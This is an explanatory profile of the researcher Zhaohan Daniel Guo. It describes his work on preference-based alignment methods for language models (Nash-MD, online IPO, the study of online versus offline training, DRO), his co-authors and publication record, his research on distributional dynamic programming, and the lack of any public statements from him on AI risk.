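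After T steps, with a suitable schedule for η, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Nash-MD's latest policy therefore converges by itself, whereas many older methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. Storing all those past policies would be impractical for a large language model. The proof covers policies that list a probability for every possible answer. For language models, Munos and colleagues used an approximation that blends the two policies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

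Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred summaries from a Nash-MD model to those from an RLHF model 59.8% of the time when the reference policy had a weight of 0.125 in the blend. The figure was 48.9% for a model that trained only against itself and 14.8% for one that trained only against the fixed reference policy. Training against that policy is also IPO's objective when the policy wrote the dataset. The researchers did not tune the methods separately, and the RLHF model learned from a reward model rather than a preference model, so they present the test as an illustration, not as evidence that NLHF is better.

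### Online IPO

IPO and Nash-MD look unrelated, since one fits a fixed dataset and the other plays a game. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that a small change to IPO connects them. In offline training the answers come from a fixed dataset. In online training the current policy writes both answers, and a preference model picks the winner. The opponent μ in IPO's solution is then the policy itself, so training can settle only where

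π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy now appears on both sides. Any policy that satisfies this condition is the best response to itself, so it is the equilibrium of the NLHF game. Calandriello and colleagues also proved that the average update of online IPO points in the same direction as the average update of self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself. Online DPO lacks this property. With two possible answers, its solution matches the equilibrium only if people are evenly split.

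Their other algorithm, IPO-MD, keeps the IPO loss but draws both answers from a blend of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for its opponent. They compared six online methods on news summarisation, training each three times, with a 770-million-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time and Nash-MD 62.1%, and it was level with IPO-MD. It beat standard reinforcement learning 79.1% of the time, but that figure is biased in its favour, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of every other method by how well it did against the reinforcement-learning model. They also found that IPO and DPO behaved very similarly when τ was small. At larger values, IPO's score fell much faster than DPO's, as expected from a loss that actually holds the policy near the reference.

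Other researchers have since built on both algorithms. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that self-play like that in online IPO converges when the policy has adjustable parameters, a setting closer to real networks. It also identifies a possible instability and proposes a method, Nash Prox, intended to remove it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adapts IPO-MD to safety training. One reason it gives is that IPO's preferences are bounded, so they cannot overwhelm the KL penalty, whereas DPO's implicit reward can.

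### Why online training does better

Online training is slower and takes more computation than offline training, because it needs a preference model and a constant supply of new answers. It also has no obvious advantage, since the preference model learns from the same human judgments that offline training uses directly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) set out to measure and explain the difference in performance.

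Tang and colleagues used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human raters and relabelled every pair of answers. The offline policies were trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, a smaller preference model was first trained on the labels, then used to label new answers as the policy generated them. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss, so the source of the answers was the main difference. Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model and did not try to equalise compute.

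In both cases performance rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, a sign that it was exploiting errors in its training signal. The online policies did better at most distances and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. The comparison favoured the offline policies, because their results pooled several settings while the online runs used only one. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

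| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Train offline on every answer from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on the chat data |
| The answers in the fixed dataset are poor | Train offline on pairs written by a finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on pairs with the quality of its answers | Little correlation |
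| A loss that contrasts two answers is to blame | Train only on the winning answer of each pair | The gap remained, except on the chat data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most revealing. Offline training on the online run's data in its original order makes exactly the same updates and ends with the same policy, but shuffling the data removes most of online training's advantage. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers need only be close to what the policy would currently write. This fits another finding, that the most reliable way to improve an offline dataset was to have the starting policy write at least one answer in each pair.

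Offline training also met the goal set by its loss without producing better writing. Offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while online policies did so in less than 50% but wrote better answers. The probability of the preferred answers fell during training in every experiment, and most in the offline ones. Offline training widened the ratio mainly by making the rejected answers even less likely, the behaviour critics of IPO's ratio had warned about.

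Some results still support the coverage explanation. When the policy trained only on winning answers, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks. The experiments used models that were small even for 2024 and a simulated rater, which is more consistent than a crowd of people. Tang and colleagues do not conclude that offline training must always do worse, since a developer who keeps refreshing the dataset is in effect training online.

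Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, puts more weight on the separate preference model. Zhang's controlled experiments compared offline DPO with versions that repeatedly collect new answers, and identified this model as a key factor in those versions' success. Zhang's offline method therefore trains a preference model first and uses its predictions to train the policy. The shuffling test suggests that the preference model isn't the whole explanation, at least for IPO, because the offline policies still fell short even though the preference model had labelled the shuffled data. The two findings are compatible if a good preference model and new answers both help.

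All these methods need comparisons between answers, which are expensive to collect, whereas users often rate a single answer, for example with a thumbs-up. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), which Guo co-wrote, presents DRO, a method that learns from one answer per prompt and a numerical reward. DRO jointly learns a policy and an estimate of the expected reward for each prompt. It outperformed an existing method for such data, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, on the UltraFeedback dataset, in tests limited to fairly small models and few tasks.

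## Co-authors, credit and present role

DRO has 18 authors, including Rafael Rafailov. Guo and other DeepMind researchers had criticised Rafailov's method, DPO, seven months earlier. It is hard to tell what any one person did on a paper with so many authors, but the publication record shows more clearly whom Guo worked with, on which subjects and for how long.

### The regular co-authors

The November 2025 version of Guo's dblp entry lists 39 items. Many are preprint and conference versions of the same paper, so the list covers 25 works. Guo wrote six of them with Brunskill and one at Microsoft. The other 18 appeared between November 2018 and April 2025, and eight people each co-authored at least seven of those. The table counts each work once, in the year it first came out.

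| Co-author | Works with Guo | Of these, on human preferences | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rémi Munos | 14 | 6 | 2018–2025 |
| Bilal Piot | 13 | 5 | 2018–2024 |
| Bernardo Avila Pires | 13 | 4 | 2018–2025 |
| Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar | 9 | 3 | 2018–2024 |
| Michal Valko | 9 | 5 | 2020–2024 |
| Yunhao Tang | 9 | 5 | 2022–2024 |
| Daniele Calandriello | 8 | 6 | 2022–2024 |
| Mark Rowland | 7 | 4 | 2022–2025 |

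Munos, who sat on Guo's thesis committee, co-authored 14 of the 18 papers. The other four include *Never Give Up* and the Agent57 paper, which Guo wrote with a largely different group of DeepMind researchers. Of the people in the table, only Piot worked on those two.

The group had formed before it took up language models. The IPO paper's seven authors were all among the 16 who wrote *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* ten months earlier. Guo moved into work on human preferences with much of his existing team rather than by joining a new one.

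### Author order

By convention in machine learning, the first author usually did the largest share of the work and the last is often the most senior. The order of the names in between is much less informative, and some groups ignore the convention. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of its language models, lists more than 3,000 people in random order.

Guo is first author of five of the 18 works, all on representations or exploration: the 2018 paper on belief states, PBL, *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, *BYOL-Explore* and the 2025 paper on mutual information. Guo shared first authorship of PBL and *BYOL-Explore*. Guo is not the last author of any of the 18.

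Guo is not the first author of any of the six preference papers. Guo is second on *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the online IPO paper and the study of online and offline training, third on DRO, and sixth on *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Being second author on three papers, behind two different first authors, suggests that Guo contributed substantially, but author order doesn't show whether Guo contributed proofs, code, experiments or the original idea.

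The IPO paper shows that a single position in an author list is weak evidence of how much someone contributed. Guo is fourth of seven authors in the October 2023 preprint and second in the 2024 conference proceedings, though the same seven people wrote both versions. Munos moved from last place to fourth, Rowland from second to fifth and Calandriello from fifth to last, while Azar, Piot and Valko stayed where they were. dblp lists both orders but gives no reason for the change. Guo may have done more of the revision, the group may have reconsidered who had done what, or the new order may mean nothing. Azar is first in both versions, so there is no basis for calling IPO Guo's method.

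The record has also been incomplete because Guo's name varies between papers. Guo has signed as "Zhaohan Daniel Guo", "Zhaohan Guo" and "Daniel Guo", and several researchers share the last name on that list. In October 2024 Guo's dblp entry lacked the preprints of IPO, online IPO and DRO, which are all signed "Daniel Guo" and have since been added. The entry did include the conference versions of IPO and online IPO, which appeared under Guo's full name, but it had no version of DRO. Anyone who counted Guo's preference papers from that page would have found five instead of six.

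Guo has co-authors on every work on the current list. The thesis, which dblp omits, is the only long text Guo wrote alone, but its main chapters draw on joint papers.

### Eight months of preference papers

A short account of Guo's career might describe a move from representation learning to the alignment of language models. The dates of first release do not fit that account very well:

- From November 2018 to May 2023 Guo co-wrote nine works, all on representations, exploration or both. The last was a paper led by Yash Chandak that used singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a matrix into its strongest patterns, for both purposes.
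- From October 2023 to May 2024 Guo co-wrote the six preference papers and nothing else.
- From June 2024 to April 2025 Guo co-wrote three works: the action-conditional theory of self-prediction, a paper on distributional dynamic programming, and the paper on mutual information. None of them is about human preferences.

The preference papers came out within eight months, on a list that covers more than six years, and the next paper on self-prediction followed the last two of them by only a month. Conference dates make the shift between topics look more abrupt than it was, because the first four preference papers to reach a conference all did so in 2024, while the self-prediction paper from June 2024 didn't appear at one until AISTATS 2025.

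Release dates are only a rough guide to when people did the work. Valko moved from DeepMind to Meta in March 2024, according to Beňo (2024), in *Slovak AI expert poached by Zuckerberg for Meta*, but he co-wrote the study of online and offline training that came out two months later. Work on the 2024 and 2025 papers may have overlapped much more than their release dates suggest.

Guo may also have kept working on language models without publishing. While at DeepMind, Tang had a core role in the post-training of Google's Gemini models up to version 1.5, according to Tang's own page. Post-training is the stage at which developers use methods such as RLHF. This work would be hard to infer from a list of Tang's papers with Guo. Guo could have had a similar role, though there is no source for this. The dates do rule out a lasting change in the subjects Guo published on.

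### Distributional dynamic programming

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (January 2025) covers a subject new to Guo's list of papers. Avila Pires is the first of its nine authors and Guo is the fourth. It appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research that year, according to the page *Pires, Bernardo Avila* in ML Anthology, an online index of the field.

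An agent's return, the discounted sum of its rewards, varies by chance from one attempt to the next. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so it rates a policy that always earns 50 as no better than one that is equally likely to earn 0 or 100. Someone who must avoid ending up with nothing would strongly prefer the first. Distributional methods track the full range of possible returns and their probabilities.

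Dynamic programming calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The distributional version does the same with whole distributions. If Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Taking the average of both sides gives the ordinary rule for values.

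Choosing the best policy is harder than calculating the returns of a given one, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose an agent is trying to maximise its chance of earning at least 100 in total, with no discounting, and has one choice left: a certain 50, or a coin toss for 0 or 100. If it has already earned 50, it should take the certain 50, which guarantees a total of 100. If it has earned nothing, only the coin toss can get it to 100. The current state may be the same in both cases, so a policy based only on that state cannot choose correctly in both. An agent maximising its average total would not have this problem, since past rewards add the same amount to every option.

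This work is closer to Guo's earlier papers on general reinforcement learning than to those on language models. Of the eight regular co-authors, only Avila Pires, Munos and Rowland rejoined Guo for it, and only Avila Pires worked on the mutual-information paper three months later.

### Where the co-authors went

Several of the others had left DeepMind. Azar did so in 2023 and later joined Cohere, another developer of language models.

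Valko, who had set up DeepMind's Paris office with Munos, became a Principal Llama Scientist at Meta in 2024, working on its Llama language models. In 2025 he became the founding researcher at Isara Labs, a start-up backed by OpenAI. He also holds a permanent research post at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and teaches in Paris.

Tang also went from DeepMind to Llama research at Meta, then worked on reasoning at the French company Mistral, and is now on the pre-training team at Anthropic. Tang's page has no dates for these moves. At Meta, both Tang and Valko worked on online reinforcement learning for Llama, soon after writing with Guo about the advantages of online training for language models. It is unclear from their pages whether Llama used any of the methods from those papers.

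Munos continued to publish with Tang. ML Anthology's *Munos, Remi* page lists three papers from 2025 that they wrote together without Guo, at least two of them on reinforcement learning for language models. The index does not list Munos's employer at the time.

Piot and Calandriello appear to have stayed at Google. Both are among the contributors to *Gemini 2.5* and to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which describes a family of models that Google releases for others to download and run. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also credits at least six more of Guo's past co-authors, including Shantanu Thakoor from *BYOL-Explore* and Koray Kavukcuoglu from BYOL.

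These departures may be one reason the preference papers stopped. By the middle of 2024 Azar and Valko had left, and the regular co-authors who remained at Google had work to do on the company's own models. This is an inference from dates and job titles, and none of the people involved has given it as the reason.

### Guo's present post

The latest dated evidence of Guo's employer is the dblp entry of November 2025, which lists the affiliation as Google DeepMind. The October 2024 version listed no affiliation. Bibliographies use such labels mainly to distinguish people with similar names, and this one includes no job title or starting date. The only title on record is "research scientist", from the Stanford laboratory's page.

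The safest description is that Guo was at Google DeepMind in late 2025, with no strong evidence of a later move. Guo is not on the list of Gemma 4 contributors, but this is weak evidence of a move because many Google DeepMind researchers do not work on Gemma. Slides for the mutual-information paper at AISTATS 2026 show that Guo's research was still reaching conferences that year, but the paper dates from April 2025.

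### Public statements

Guo has no known interviews, essays or talks on the risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it. None of his 25 works on dblp appears from its title to be about either subject.

Several of the preference papers have "alignment" in their titles. In these papers, the word means training a language model to give the answers that people prefer. Some researchers use it more broadly, for the problem of keeping very capable AI systems from acting against human interests. A person could work on alignment in the narrower sense because they worry about catastrophe, want to make a better product, or find the mathematics interesting.

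*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* claims that a mixture of answers represents a divided public better than a single winning answer does, which is the closest Guo's publications come to a political argument. The conference version has eighteen authors, with Guo listed sixth, so it is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about AI governance.

The thesis is better evidence of Guo's own opinions, but it deals with practical problems, such as the drawbacks of trial and error with real robots and patients.
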